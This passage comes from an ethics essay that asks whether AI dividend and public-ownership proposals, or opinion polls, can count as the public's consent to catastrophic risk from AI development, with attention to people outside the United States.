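Whether a $1,000 dividend is generous or trivial depends on the danger. If someone would want $1,000 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, the dividend would fully compensate her for that risk. For a 1-in-100 chance, she would want at least $100,000 at the same rate, and probably much more, since people usually want a higher rate for larger risks of death. A dividend could be enough for a risk of several per cent only if most of the compensation came from other benefits, such as the medicine that Bostrom hopes for.

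Shares in AI companies are also a poor way to insure people against harm from AI. They are worth most if everything goes well, and a disaster serious enough to ruin the companies would also ruin a fund that held their shares. A fund that also invests in the wider economy could survive the failure of one company, but not a catastrophe that destroyed the economy. A citizen who could sell her stake today would at least have the money before anything went wrong, but she would gain little from a stake she had to keep.

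Both American plans leave out most of the people in danger. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's paper mostly concerns the United States, although the company says solutions must ultimately be global. Sanders's plan fits his own argument badly. If AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, a Brazilian novelist whose books a company used has at least as good a claim to the proceeds as an Iowa farmer who has written nothing. The argument from danger also covers her, since an AI catastrophe might kill her too. Americans have a special claim only because their government can tax the companies.

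Donald Trump has also spoken in favour of giving the public a stake, saying it would make people "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Partners normally decide together whether to start a business and how much risk to take. A dividend alone would make people more like B when she cashes D's cheque, because they would share in the profits of a project that went ahead without anyone asking them.

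Sanders's commission comes closest to giving people a say, because it could vote against a dangerous project. The President would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them, so Americans would have roughly the kind of representation that B has through her mayor. But the dividends would depend on the companies' growth, so the commission might hesitate to block a project that was expected to double the dividends, and the public might press it to let the project go ahead. People outside America would bear the danger but receive no dividend and have no representative on the commission.

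None of these AI plans requires other countries' informed consent, whereas the Nagoya Protocol generally requires it for medicines made from their plants. A company can build a dangerous model without anything from Malawi, so Malawi cannot insist on being asked.

### What can a poll show?

Public ownership seems popular. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69 per cent supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund. This measures how people think the gains should be divided, but not whether they accept the danger. Someone may think AI companies should stop immediately and still want them to pay the public for as long as they carry on, just as B can oppose D's terminal and still want her 60.

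Suppose a better survey asked people directly whether they would accept a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe in return for $1,000 a year and a good prospect of longer life, and 69 per cent said yes. The developer would still not have their consent. Respondents would be giving a pollster their opinion, knowing that the companies would go ahead whatever they said. Those who said yes would also have no authority to answer for the 31 per cent who did not, or for the millions who were not asked. If the survey covered only Americans, it would not show what anyone else would accept.

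A poll could still provide evidence of what people would say if a developer did ask, but, as Enoch argues, it would not give them the final decision. It could also show how offering money affects their answer. Some people may take an AI dividend as a sign of danger or as a bribe, as Swiss residents may have done when researchers asked about payment for living near nuclear waste. A developer who says the public would gladly accept the risk for a share of the profits could test this by asking about the risk and the money together. If most people refused, the developer could no longer claim even their hypothetical consent.
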